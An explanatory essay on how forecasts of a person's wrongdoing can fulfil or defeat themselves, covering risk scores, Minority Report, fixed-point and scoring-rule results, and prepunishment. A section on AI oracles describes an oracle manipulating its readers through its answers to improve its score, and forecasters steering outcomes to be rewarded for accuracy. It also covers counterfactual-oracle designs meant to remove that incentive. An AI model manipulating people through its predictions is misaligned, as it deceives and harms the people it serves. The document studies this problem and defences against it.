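# Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions of individual wrongdoing

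## What it means for a forecast to change the act it forecasts

Judges, probation officers, police forces, employers and schools all forecast whether a particular person will do wrong. A judge who sets bail estimates whether the defendant will commit a crime before the trial. A school that hears of a threat has to decide whether the pupil means it. Acting on such a forecast can change whether the wrong happens, whereas acting on a weather forecast doesn't change the weather. A reflexive prediction is one that changes the chance of the predicted event by being made, known or acted on. A self-fulfilling prediction makes the predicted act more likely, and a self-defeating one makes it less likely.

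The American sociologist Robert Merton gave self-fulfilling predictions their name in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), which illustrates them with a parable about a bank. In 1932, a false rumour spreads that the Last National Bank is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queue frightens other depositors, and the bank fails within two days. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as an initially false description of a situation that leads people to behave in a way that makes it true. By contrast, astronomers' predictions do not affect the orbit of Halley's comet. Merton added that the prophet can afterwards cite the bank's failure as proof of having been right from the start, and called the result a "reign of error".

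Merton's main concern was race, and one of the essay's examples comes close to a forecast of wrongdoing. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions because, they said, Black workers broke strikes. After the First World War, thousands of Black workers who were jobless and shut out of the unions took jobs with employers whose staff were on strike. Merton argued that exclusion had led to the strikebreaking, since Black strikebreaking had virtually disappeared wherever unions had since admitted Black members. This evidence suggests he was right, but the unions that admitted Black members may have differed from the others in other ways too.

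In a footnote, Merton mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so that the forecast fails. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, takes the standard example from the philosopher Buck. An economist forecasts a wheat glut and a fall in prices, farmers believe it and plant something else, and the glut never comes. Karl Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect". In the Greek legend, an oracle warns King Laius that his son will kill him. Laius abandons the baby, and other people raise him, so Oedipus does not recognise his father when they meet, and he kills him in a fight. This forecast is about one person and one crime, and Laius's precaution helps to bring the crime about.

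Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as starting from a false belief, but when the forecast is about people, it can be hard to say whether the belief was false. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, gives the example of police who attack an unruly crowd, which then fights back. There may be no good answer to whether the crowd was peaceable beforehand. Biggs asks instead what would have happened if the police had believed something else and held back. If the crowd would then have gone home, the police's belief helped to produce the violence, whether or not it was false at the start.

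Philosophers have also disagreed about how much a forecast has to change. On what Harel calls the popular definition, the way a forecast reaches the public has to help make it true or false. Kopec, in 2011, required only that it change the probability of the event. This weaker test suits forecasts about individuals, which are usually given as risks. A forecast that raises a man's risk of offending from 30% to 45% has affected him even if he never offends. Harel would also limit the idea to cases where people react to a belief that the forecast gave them. That excludes, for example, a scholar who predicts the number of papers in a set of journals and makes the number right by publishing the prediction there. But it probably excludes too much for wrongdoing, because a rule that jails everyone above a certain score changes what happens whether or not anybody believes the score.

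### Four routes from the forecast to the act

A forecast of one person's wrongdoing can have an effect because the person or other people learn of it, because the predictor acts on it, or because the predictor watches more closely and so records more. Secrecy prevents only some of these effects. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts a 1954 argument by the economists Grunberg and Modigliani, who distinguished public predictions from private ones, which in their account have no causal power. A forecast in a confidential police file is private in the everyday sense, but it has causal power if officers act on it.

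Experimental evidence suggests that people move towards forecasts about themselves. Bauer's (2022) registry entry for the project, *Mirror Mirror on the Wall (Additional data collection)*, describes an investment game played for money. The experimenters vary whether the investor and the recipient see an assessment, by a human expert or a machine-learning model, of how likely the recipient is to repay. Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, found that disclosing badly wrong algorithmic scores pulled recipients' behaviour towards the scores. They offer two explanations. A score may act as an anchor, a starting point for the recipient's idea of what others expect. It may also provide an excuse, since a recipient who knows that the investor saw a low score can decide that the investor never expected much. When investors had overridden the assessment, the effect appeared only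 if the assessment came from an algorithm. Failing to repay a stranger in a game is a mild wrong, so the experiment shows that a forecast can influence the act it predicts, but not how strong that influence is for crime. Some people would presumably take a low score as a warning and behave better.

The best-known evidence about what happens when other people learn of a forecast comes from a school experiment. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens, 2023) uses it as its central example. In the 1960s Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson picked about a fifth of the children in an elementary school at random and told their teachers that a test had identified these children as likely to make remarkable gains. Eight months later the children's IQ scores had risen significantly more than those of their classmates. Biggs suspects that teachers in later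 repetitions may have grown wary of psychologists with lists of talented pupils, which would hide some of the effect. A forecast of wrongdoing raises a similar worry that an employer who hears an applicant is likely to steal will turn the applicant away, leaving them with less to lose, even if they never find out why they were rejected.

A predictor is an intervening predictor when it, or someone acting for it, acts to stop the wrong it forecasts. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) makes the general point, in the language of causal inference, that using a predictive model is itself an intervention on the people it scores. In *Making a Murderer*, Khosrowi and van Basshuysen (2023) use an invented case to show how such an intervention can lead to the kind of wrong it was meant to prevent. Terrell, who is 18 and has no record, faces a drug charge. A risk assessment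 tool rates him as likely to reoffend, so the judge rules out probation and gives him the maximum sentence of five years. In prison a cellmate extorts money from him, and he joins a gang for protection. Within six months of his release he shoots a man dead for the gang, and anyone checking the tool's record will count its prediction as correct.

The links in this chain exist outside the story, although it is unclear how often they occur together. In *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin case, the sentencing court cited the defendant's scores on COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, among its reasons for refusing probation. It later maintained that it would have passed the same sentence without considering the scores. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen reply that the court should instead have asked what it would have done had the scores been different. For the other link, from prison to later crime, they rely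 on studies that compare people who went to prison with similar people who did not. That evidence is weaker than an experiment would be, because judges do not hand out prison terms at random.

Closer watching is different, because it can make a forecast look right without changing the person's conduct. King and Mertens separate the two effects with the example of a teacher who expects a pupil to do well. The teacher may set harder work, so that the pupil learns more, or may mark the same essay more generously. Police who expect a man to steal can produce the second kind of effect. If they follow him and not his neighbour, and both steal twice a year, his thefts are the ones that end in arrest. The forecast has then fulfilled itself if it was that he "will be arrested", but not if it was that he "will steal", because he would have stolen anyway. The watching may even deter him from some thefts,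 so that his offending falls while his arrests rise.

King and Mertens use a thought experiment to show how much error a self-fulfilling forecast can hide. A software fault makes a police department's crime forecasts random, and nobody notices. One captain sends extra officers wherever the software forecasts crime. They record more crime there, and the captain's trust in the software grows. Another captain rotates the officers without changing how many patrol each area, notices that the forecasts do not match the records, and starts asking questions. These forecasts concern places, but a random list of names would work in the same way. A self-defeating forecast can look wrong even if it was right. King and Mertens treat this problem as less serious because a visible miss prompts a check. With wrongdoing, the check can mislead, since a forecast that led someone to prevent a crime leaves the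 same record as a forecast that was simply wrong.

### One person, four correct forecasts

Ruben, a hypothetical man, has a conviction for burglary. If the authorities leave him alone, his chance of committing another burglary this year is 30%. If officers harass him by stopping him every week and turning up at his work until he loses the job, it is 45%. If the authorities help him with steadier work and a counsellor, it is 15%. While they detain him, it is 0%.

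All four figures are correct, and they concern the same man on the same day. They do not conflict, because each holds under a different policy. The baseline forecast is what the person would do if the predictor took no action, which for Ruben means 30%. The outcome forecast is what the person will in fact do, given everything, including what the predictor does. Nobody can work that out for Ruben without also forecasting the authorities. If they have not made up their minds, the calculation weights each policy by its own chance:

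chance of offending = sum over policies of (chance of the policy × chance of offending under it)

Suppose they are equally likely to harass him or to help him. The outcome forecast is then 0.5 × 45% + 0.5 × 15% = 30%. This equals the baseline, although in this version nobody will leave Ruben alone. Someone who finds "30%" in his file cannot tell from the number whether it is the baseline or the outcome forecast.

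The choice of policy can also depend on the forecast. Suppose the police detain everyone with a forecast above 40%. If an analyst who expects harassment forecasts 45% for Ruben, the police detain him and the real chance drops to zero. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the rule that links each possible forecast to the result it produces the response function. A forecast that is still correct after everyone has reacted to it is a fixed point.

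Actual risk scores often fail to separate these questions. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen quote the designers of a 1998 British reconviction score, which strongly influenced COMPAS, as saying that it does not take account of the sentence given. Such a score reflects the mix of sentences courts were giving when the data were collected. It can also pick up old prejudices. Suppose that judges once jailed people with blue hair more often, for no good reason, and that prison makes people more likely to reoffend. Blue hair will then predict reoffending, but the link will vanish once a statistician compares only people who received the same sentence. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen want a separate forecast for each sentence the court might pass, and in 2023 they knew of no tool that provided this.

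Even separate forecasts are hard to check, because Ruben lives through this year only once, under one policy. If he spends it in a cell and commits no burglary, that outcome is consistent with a baseline of either 5% or 95%. His record therefore cannot show whether he is a counterfactual wrongdoer, someone who does not commit the wrong but would have done so had nobody intervened, or a false positive, someone forecast to offend who would not have offended. An experimenter who randomly assigns many similar men to different policies can estimate the average effect of each policy, but cannot identify which of the detained men would have offended.

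The zero also lasts only as long as the detention. Terrell could not have shot the gang's debtor from his cell, but he did so within six months of getting out.

### What "future wrongdoer" could mean

Somebody who calls Ruben a future wrongdoer could mean any of these:

- He will in fact offend.
- He would offend if left alone.
- He would offend whatever the predictor did.
- He already has the intention or the disposition to offend.

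Terrell will in fact offend. But in the story he would not have killed anyone if the judge had given him probation, so he is not a man who would offend whatever the court did. If probation counts as leaving him alone, he is also not a man who would offend if left alone. Nothing suggests that he intended to kill anyone when the judge sentenced him. A man whom the police arrest on his way to a robbery is nearly the opposite case. He intends the robbery and would have carried it out, but he does not commit it.

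Whether a person would offend whatever the predictor did depends heavily on which actions the predictor could take. If it can lock people up and the locks never fail, no one fits that description. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen use a narrower version, a defendant who would reoffend after any of the available sentences. Their example is a member of a white supremacist terrorist organisation who will return to it after either prison or probation.

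Intention and disposition are different things, but both are facts about the present, so in principle somebody could look for them now. A man who plans to rob a shop may lose his nerve, while a man with a violent temper may have no plan and may never be provoked into violence.

The baseline meaning has its own difficulty, because a 30% chance that Ruben would offend if left alone can be understood in two ways. The difference matters to anyone considering prepunishment, that is, punishment for a predicted offence before it occurs. There may already be a fact about whether he would offend, and the 30% only measures the forecaster's uncertainty. In that case, if the police detain a hundred men like him, about thirty of them would have offended and about seventy would be false positives, and the police cannot tell which are which. Or the matter may still be open, with nothing about Ruben or his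 surroundings settling it yet. Detaining the hundred would still prevent about thirty burglaries, but there would be no particular thirty men who would have committed them.

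## A forecast read by the person it is about: The Minority Report

Ruben never sees his file. If he did, the forecaster would also have to predict his reaction, which might depend on the forecast. Philip K. Dick's 1956 short story *The Minority Report* follows a man who does see the forecast about him, through three forecasts about the same murder.

In the story, a police agency called Precrime detains people before they can offend. Three "precogs", who have severe disabilities and can see a week or two ahead, babble all day while machines turn their speech into punched cards, each naming a future offender. The police take the people named to a detention camp, and felonies have fallen by 99.8%. John Anderton, who founded the agency, admits to his new assistant that the people in the camp have broken no law. The last murder happened five years ago, when the killer escaped the police even though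 they knew the time, place and victim. It is the only murder forecast Anderton mentions that anyone could check against a real murder.

Then a card comes out with Anderton's own name on it. According to the card, he will kill Leopold Kaplan, a man he has never heard of, within a week.

Anderton goes on the run and learns from the radio why Precrime has three precogs. As with computers, if two disagree, a third can show which of them is probably right. When two agree, the agency acts on their "majority report". Donna and Mike had agreed that Anderton would kill Kaplan, and Jerry had dissented. Anderton gets back into the building and plays Jerry's tape. Jerry had foreseen a future in which Anderton already knew about the forecast, changed his mind and killed nobody.

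Anderton takes the tape as proof of his innocence. Kaplan, a retired general who wants the army to take back power from the police, gets a copy and plans to read it out at a rally to discredit Precrime. When Anderton later plays the other two tapes, he finds that Donna and Mike had foreseen quite different events.

| Precog | What Anderton has learned in the future the precog sees | What he does |
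|---|---|---|
| Donna | Kaplan is plotting against the police | Kills Kaplan |
| Jerry | Donna has forecast that he will kill Kaplan | Changes his mind, to protect his job and his life |
| Mike | Jerry has forecast that he will not kill Kaplan, which helps Kaplan's plot | Kills Kaplan, to save Precrime |

At the rally, Kaplan reads Jerry's report aloud, starts on the other two, sees what is in them, and runs. Anderton shoots him dead and goes into exile on another planet.

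So there was never a majority. Two computers that reach the same answer support each other only if they worked on the same problem, and Donna and Mike did not. Donna's report is a baseline forecast, about a man who knows of no forecast, while Mike's is an outcome forecast, about a man who knows of two. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Minority Report* entry, all three are minority reports and the third supersedes the others. The entry adds that the film dropped this idea as too complex.

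Anderton's explanation, that Mike was right because no later report invalidated his, is incomplete, because Anderton listened to Mike's tape before he went to the rally and could have changed his mind again. Mike's forecast was a fixed point: it stayed correct after Anderton heard it because he still had a reason to shoot. Donna had also forecast that he would kill Kaplan, but he responded to her forecast by deciding not to. His reaction to each forecast depended on everything he had learned by then, not just on whether the latest forecast was "murder" or "no murder".

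Kaplan tells the crowd that every forecast of a crime cancels itself, so there would have been no crimes even without the arrests. This doesn't follow from Anderton's case, because he changed his mind after seeing his card, and ordinary suspects don't see theirs. His wife Lisa asks whether the others would have changed their minds too if Precrime had simply told them. Anderton replies that it would have been too great a risk. If they would have, the camp holds people who would have killed if left alone and uninformed, but not if they had been warned. Precrime punishes these people in advance to prevent their crimes, without ever having tried a warning.

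### When a published forecast can be right

Economists had argued about Kaplan's claim long before Dick wrote the story. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace it to Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would cause activity that made it wrong. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani replied to him in *The Predictability of Social Events*, which dealt with prices, and Herbert Simon replied in a paper on election polls, which can draw voters towards the leader or the underdog. Both papers showed that a forecast can change the outcome and still be right, because the forecaster can allow for the change in advance.

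Let f be the forecast chance that a person will offend, from 0 to 1, and let r(f) be the real chance once that forecast is out. The forecast is right when r(f) = f, which makes f a fixed point of r. The 1954 result, in its simplest form, is that at least one fixed point exists whenever r is continuous, meaning that the real chance never jumps as the forecast gradually changes. Because r(f) always lies between 0 and 1, the gap r(f) − f is at least zero when f is 0 and at most zero when f is 1. The gap is also continuous, so it must equal zero for some f, and that forecast is right. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the argument to several quantities at once.

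Take Nadia, a hypothetical woman who heeds warnings. A forecast of 0 leaves her with a 60% chance of shoplifting this year, and higher forecasts steadily lower it:

r(f) = 0.6 − 0.4f

Setting f equal to 0.6 − 0.4f gives f = 0.6/1.4, or about 43%. If the forecaster tells Nadia 43%, her chance of stealing is 43%. The forecast is accurate, but it is also self-defeating because it makes her less likely to steal than a forecast of 0 would.

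A forecaster who does not know the formula can find the correct forecast by testing forecasts on many people like Nadia and revising them. A forecast of 60% produces a real chance of 36%. Using 36% as the next forecast produces 45.6%, and the next two rounds give 41.8% and 43.3%. Each error is 40% of the size of the one before and in the opposite direction. This works because Nadia's reactions are fairly mild. If she were so contrary that r(f) = 1 − f, the correct forecast would be 50%, but revisions starting from 30% would alternate between 70% and 30% forever.

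Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, stresses that, under the theorem, a forecaster who wants to be right first time must know the whole response function, including how far people will believe the forecast. If Nadia gave forecasts half as much weight, for example, her response would be 0.6 − 0.2f and the right forecast would be 50%. A correct forecast can therefore exist even when nobody knows enough to find it. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) considers richer economic models and finds that even an otherwise well-behaved economy may have no statistically correct public prediction, unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data.

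For a single person the weak point is continuity, because people often react to a threshold. Owen has a history of burglary. If he reads a forecast below 50% he relaxes, carries on seeing his old accomplices and has an 80% chance of another burglary. If he reads 50% or more he takes fright and moves in with his sister, and the chance drops to 10%:

r(f) = 0.8 if f is below 0.5, and 0.1 otherwise

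No forecast is right for Owen. If the forecast is below 50%, the correct figure is 80%, and if it is 50% or higher, the correct figure is 10%. Anderton is in the same position when he has only Donna's and Jerry's reports to react to.

A forecaster who deals with many Owens and may randomise can partly avoid this problem. Suppose the forecaster tells 56% of them "49%" and the rest "50%". The average forecast is then about 49%, and about 49% of the men commit a burglary. Someone who checks the records and groups together all forecasts of roughly one half will find nothing wrong. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved a far more general version: a forecaster can always find randomised forecasts that pass such checks, and can do so efficiently, even if people's response to the forecast jumps. But Perdomo also showed that these forecasts can pass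 while explaining none of the variation in what people do. That is close to what happens here. Every man gets a forecast of about one half, but no individual forecast is correct, because those who read "49%" have a real chance of 80% and those who read "50%" have a real chance of 10%.

Pavel has the opposite problem. His employer reads his forecast too, and dismisses anyone at 50% or more. Pavel then loses his flat and falls back on the people he used to steal with:

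r(f) = 0.3 if f is below 0.5, and 0.95 otherwise

Forecasts of 30% and 95% are both accurate for Pavel, so whoever picks between them is deciding how likely he is to offend.

### What happens when accuracy is the only goal

Suppose Pavel's forecaster gets paid for accuracy and for nothing else. A common measure is the squared error, which is (1 − f)² if he offends and f² if he does not, so that a lower number is better. The expected squared error is:

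r(f) × (1 − f)² + (1 − r(f)) × f²

For a forecast of 30%, the expected squared error is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. For 95%, it is 0.95 × 0.0025 + 0.05 × 0.9025 = 0.0475, and no other forecast has a lower one. A forecaster who understands how Pavel's employer will react, and who cares only about the payment, therefore issues 95%. Among a hundred men like Pavel, about 95 then offend, compared with about 30 if the forecast had been 30%, even if nobody wanted the burglaries. Nearly certain events are easier to forecast than doubtful ones, so rewarding accuracy also rewards making events nearly certain. If some forecast could have cut Pavel's chance of offending to 2%, the same payment would have favoured that forecast.

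Squared error is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters do best on average by reporting what they really believe. This is guaranteed only if the forecast doesn't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) cites a 1956 paper by McCarthy that states this assumption explicitly. Chan (2022) showed in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* that when forecasts do affect the event, proper scoring rules can reward experts for using their predictions to manipulate the world.

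*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives machine-learning names to the two standards used here. A model is performatively stable if no other model would better fit the data that arise once it is in use. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when each model is judged on the data that its own use would produce. For Pavel, 30% and 95% are both stable, but only 95% is optimal. Outdated models are usually retrained on the newest data, and Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that retraining converges on a stable model if, among other conditions, people's reactions are mild enough. Retraining isn't designed to find the optimal model. A forecaster who begins at 30% for men like Pavel and retrains every year will stay at 30%. One who begins at 60%, perhaps because of bad data, will move to 95% and stay there, and the records will match the forecast every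 year from then on. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason. They also distinguish learning, or fitting the world as it is, from steering, or moving the world to where it is easier to fit.

Steering can also make forecasts slightly false. Nadia's only correct forecast is about 42.9%, but a forecaster paid for accuracy would do better to issue 44.4%, which has the lowest expected squared error. That forecast lowers her real chance to 42.2%. Moving the chance further from 50% reduces the expected error by more than overstating the risk adds to it. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point. In the paper's simulations, the gap between the forecast and the real chance was often more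 than 5 to 10 percentage points, far larger than Nadia's. The paper also identifies scoring rules that bring the best forecast as close as one likes to a fixed point, provided there are only two possible outcomes and the forecaster's influence is limited. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can guarantee this.

Two recent surveys show that much of this remains theory when applied to people. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain that the data a model produces are enough to confirm that it is stable, but confirming that it is optimal requires knowing how every alternative would perform on the data that alternative would produce. In Pavel's case, someone would have to issue forecasts above 50% to find out how they affect people. The basic theory also assumes that people's reactions to a model don't depend on the models they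 encountered before, though some newer work drops this assumption. Anderton would violate it, because he refrains when he first learns that he will kill Kaplan but kills him when he learns it again.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews 84 works and takes its running examples from hospitals. A forecast of death can come true because it leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and a forecast of readmission can fail because it prompts follow-up care that keeps the patient at home. Judged on accuracy alone, the forecast that led to a death would look better than the one that helped a patient recover. The same distortion affects accuracy checks of a crime-risk model already in use.

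### Oracles that forecast as if nobody will read

Some of the work on these incentives is about AI oracles, systems that only answer questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) made the worst-case assumption that such a system would manipulate its readers through its answers if this raised its score. Their proposal, the counterfactual oracle, removes that incentive. At random times, the answer stays hidden from everyone, and an automatic process scores it against what happens. When people do read the answer, the oracle gets no score. Its best policy is therefore to forecast what will happen if nobody reads the answer, and it gains nothing by influencing anyone.

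That is a baseline forecast, which may be wrong once someone reads it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. If the forecast stayed hidden, each company made a fixed profit. If investors saw it, the company made 70% of that profit plus 60% of the forecast, so a company that would have made 6 and had a forecast of 6 made 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. Pavel would benefit from such an oracle. If his chance is 30% when nobody forecasts anything, the oracle forecasts 30%, his employer keeps him on, and the forecast is right. If Nadia's chance without a forecast is 60%, she would read "60%" and her real chance would drop to 36%.

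People may want a forecast like this to turn out wrong. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that users who ask an oracle about future risks hope its predictions will defeat themselves. But the oracle learns only from cases in which its answer stays hidden, so training it to forecast murders means letting a few predicted murders go ahead without a warning. The paper suggests a design that hides the answer only inside the system's model of the world. This spares the victims, but the forecast is then only as good as the model.

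Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to asking the counterfactual question. Someone who asks an oracle a question will read the answer, so a forecast that assumes they won't describes the wrong world. Heitzig prefers to ask what will happen once the answer is out, and accepts that this question often has several correct answers. Choosing among them is an act, so the oracle should not choose. It should report a set of probabilities, calculated by a rule its designers fix in advance. The set must contain every probability that could result from a reader acting on all or any part of it. The oracle reports the smallest set that meets this condition and predicts nothing that could not come about.

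If Pavel's chance is again 30% when the oracle declines to answer, Heitzig's main rule gives a single forecast of 30%. A variant that must include every self-fulfilling number would give the range from 30% to 95%. The main rule protects Pavel because it starts from the case where nobody has forecast anything, but Heitzig chose it to leave the oracle no discretion, not to keep people out of trouble. The wide range better reflects what could happen, but it is awkward for the employer, who has to decide whether to keep him. Pavel's chance of offending then depends on how the employer interprets the range.

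### Predicting a contrary person

A lamp could be wired to turn on when someone says "off" and turn off when someone says "on". Any prediction announced to the lamp would be false, but an onlooker who knew what someone would say to it could correctly predict the result by writing it down in advance and keeping the paper hidden. A person who always defies the forecasts they hear seems to be in the same position. Philosophers have disagreed about whether such a person shows anything more than the lamp does, and in particular whether human action would be unpredictable even if determinism were true, meaning that the past and the laws of nature settled everything that happens.

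Michael Scriven argued in 1965 that a contrary person can defeat even a secret forecast if she has the same data and computing power as the predictor, because she can work out the forecast herself and do the opposite. David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied the following year that Scriven had assumed both could finish their calculations. Each has to work out what the other will calculate, so the more time one has, the more the other needs. If each needs a minute more than the other has, either one can finish, but not both. When the predictor has enough time, the contrary person does not, so the secret forecast can be right.

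The reply refutes the claim that some people are unpredictable to everybody. It helps the police less, because their methods may be simple. If a force publishes a points-based risk score, a suspect can add up her own points in a minute and deliberately do the opposite of what the score predicts. The score fails because it leaves out her reaction to it, and a forecaster who knew she had looked could predict her behavior more accurately.

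In 1960, Donald MacKay granted that a scientist who watched someone's brain might secretly predict her choice perfectly, but he argued that there was no forecast she would be bound to accept before choosing. If the forecast leaves out the effect of her believing it, it goes out of date when she believes it. If it allows for that effect, it is right on condition that she believes it, so she makes no mistake by rejecting it. Nadia's 43% is a forecast of the second kind. It is correct if she takes it seriously, but if she throws the letter away, her chance is still 60%. MacKay thought this left the person's choice open in a sense that matters for freedom and responsibility. That is doubtful, because the scientist's secret forecast can be true the whole time. The argument shows that Nadia can't use the forecast as a substitute for making up her mind, but it gives no reason to doubt that the forecaster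 knows what she will do.

A forecast can come true even if the person it is about reads it and tries to prove it wrong. In 1968 Alvin Goldman imagined finding a "book of life" in a library, an old volume that correctly describes his whole life up to the present minute. He looks ahead and finds an entry saying that he will be reading that very sentence at a stated time, so he shuts the book to prove it wrong. Then he gets lost in a memory, misremembers the time, opens the book to check that the moment has passed, and finds himself reading the sentence at the stated minute. An author who knew about his plan, his daydream and his poor memory could have written a true book that he would read. Goldman did not think that determinism guaranteed such a book for everyone, and there may be none for a reader with a good memory and a firm resolve to do the opposite of what it predicts.

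In 2019, Jenann Ismael considered the hardest case, in which a predictor who knows the full state of the universe must announce a forecast to a device built to contradict it. Ismael argues that determinism doesn't guarantee that this predictor will succeed. The laws and the complete state of the world determine what the device will do, but that state includes the predictor and whatever the predictor is about to say. If every possible announcement would be false, the laws and that state also determine that the predictor will say something false or say nothing. An observer outside the universe could know all of this without contradiction.

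In his speech, Kaplan treats "nobody can correctly tell him" as if it meant "nobody can predict him". Owen's case shows the difference. No single number is right once Owen has read it, but a forecaster who knows which letter is in the post can correctly say in private that his chance of committing a burglary is 80% or 10%, depending on the letter. The forecaster may also be able to tell Owen both figures truthfully, along with the letter that leads to each, if hearing them does not change how he reacts. But until someone has decided what, if anything, to tell him, there may be no single answer to how likely he is to commit a burglary.

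## Punished for an offence that still happens: Algy the speeder

Algy is a driver in a thought experiment that the philosopher Christopher New published in 1992. Unlike Owen, whose reaction falsifies any forecast he reads, Algy gives the police a correct forecast of his own offence. He plans to break the speed limit at 10:31 the next morning on Wilderness One, a remote Alaskan road with radar but no patrols. He radios Ben, a traffic policeman, and offers to pay the fine if Ben issues the ticket before the offence. If Ben waits until afterwards, Algy will leave the country and pay nothing. In *Speeding Indeed* (2025), Futility Closet's retelling, Ben writes a ticket with the next day's date, takes it to Algy's house, gets a cheque from Algy's wife and cashes it. Algy speeds at 10:31 the next day, as planned.

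New expected most people to think the ticket was wrong. According to Greene's *The Real-Life Issue of Prepunishment* (2022), New called that reaction "mere prejudice". New suggested that our limited knowledge of the future may be the only thing that stops us from punishing people before their crimes.

In *What's Wrong with Prepunishment?*, Kaiserman presents a tougher version of the case, called Speedster. Algy no longer volunteers, since criminals seldom do, and the penalty is no longer a fine, because a fine can look like a fee for the right to speed. Ben knows that Algy will speed tomorrow and that he won't be able to punish Algy afterwards, perhaps because Algy will have diplomatic immunity by then. So Ben arrests him and imprisons him for one night. Algy is released in the morning and speeds.

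"Algy will speed tomorrow" is an outcome forecast. It already takes the night in prison into account, and the radar can confirm it. Ben isn't trying to stop the offence, so the prepunishment is non-preventive. Algy would also have sped if Ben had left him alone, so the baseline forecast is the same. Calling Algy a future wrongdoer means only that he will do wrong. Tomlin (2015), in *Should Retributivists Prefer Pre-Punishment?*, suggests that anyone who prepunishes should know both that the person will offend if punished and that they would offend if not, because it seems wrong to punish someone for a crime they will commit only if punished.

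One worry is that Ben has sold Algy a permit to speed. Lake, another philosopher in this debate, puts it in terms of debt. If punishment repays a debt to society and Algy has paid early, society now seems to owe him an offence. New replied that a customer who pays in advance has a right to the goods because the seller agreed to supply them, and the police have made no such agreement. Tomlin points out that ordinary punishment raises the same puzzle. A man may serve a full sentence for a murder he didn't commit, but hardly anyone would say this entitles him to commit one. The worry has some force against New's version, where Algy asks for the ticket, but much less against Speedster.

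### Whether Algy is innocent

The natural objection is that Ben has punished an innocent man. Following New, Kaiserman separates three things that "innocent" could mean here:

- Algy never has committed this offence and never will.
- Nothing in Algy's present state of mind deserves blame.
- Algy has not committed the offence yet.

Algy will commit the offence, so he isn't innocent in the sense of never doing it. His mind isn't blameless either, because he intends to speed. A blameless mind would also be a strange test of innocence, since a burglar who sincerely reformed before the police caught him would pass it. Algy hasn't sped yet, but pointing this out only restates the disagreement, because the objector still has to explain why it matters so much whether the punishment comes before or after the offence.

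Perhaps the ticket seems acceptable only because Algy has already done wrong by planning to speed. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Ethics of Prepunishment (Part One)* (2012) reports New's answer that Ben imposes the normal fine for speeding and enters speeding on Algy's record. If Algy then stayed at home, Ben would owe him a refund for a speeding fine but could keep a fine for planning to speed. Lake considers cases in which Algy does not intend to speed. Algy might merely expect to give in to temptation once he is on the road, or have no idea that he will speed, while Ben still knows that he will. Lake thinks New's argument covers these cases too, and counts this against it, because a driver who knows nothing of the offence could hardly understand the punishment.

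Many philosophers hold that what a person deserves now can depend only on what has already happened. Kaiserman doubts this and borrows an example from Fred Feldman, in which a soldier volunteers for a suicide mission and the army honours him before he leaves. If he backs out at the last minute, many people would feel that he never deserved the honour, which suggests that it was for the mission rather than for volunteering. New used a similar example in 1995, of commanders who decorate kamikaze pilots before take-off.

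Williams, in *Beyond Minority Report*, calls Feldman's examples spurious and maintains that prepunishment always punishes the innocent. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Ethics of Pre-Punishment (Part Two)* (2012) suggests that we may rightly set a higher standard for harming people than for rewarding them. That seems the better objection. The soldier's medal makes it plausible that people can sometimes deserve something for what they have yet to do, but giving medals too readily risks much less harm than imprisoning people too readily.

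Retributivists, who think punishment is right because offenders deserve it, can also defend Ben in another way. They can concede that Algy deserves no punishment tonight but say that he is being punished in advance. New compared this to buying a television, where the buyer can pay before or after delivery as long as the account balances. Tomlin calls this the Debt version and points out that until 10:31 Ben is punishing someone who doesn't deserve it. Most of us think that is worse than letting someone who deserves punishment escape it, so a retributivist of this kind will usually prefer to punish afterwards. In Speedster nobody can punish Algy afterwards, so the choice is between a few hours of undeserved prison and an offence that is never punished.

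Tomlin contrasts this with the view that Algy already deserves his punishment tonight, and finds that this view can have stranger implications. A retributivist who holds it and also thinks that justice should come as soon as possible must conclude that every hour of waiting is an injustice, and that punishing Algy early is better than punishing him late, even when both are possible. Some will take this as a reason to reject the view.

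The advance-payment defence also works only if the offence goes ahead. Milevski (2014), in *The Utilitarian Justification of Prepunishment*, finds it paradoxical that retributivists must insist on this to justify a practice meant to prevent crime. The paradox is milder here because Ben isn't trying to prevent anything, but it is still odd that a policeman has a reason to hope Algy speeds. If Algy's car breaks down at 10:15, the road is safer, but Ben has jailed a man for an offence that never happened.

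### A last chance to change his mind

Saul Smilansky answered New in 1994 with an argument about respect. Until Algy speeds, he can still decide not to, and Smilansky called this period a "window of moral opportunity". Punishing him during this period treats his choice as if he had already made it. Ordinary punishment doesn't show this disrespect because it comes after the offence, when he can no longer choose differently.

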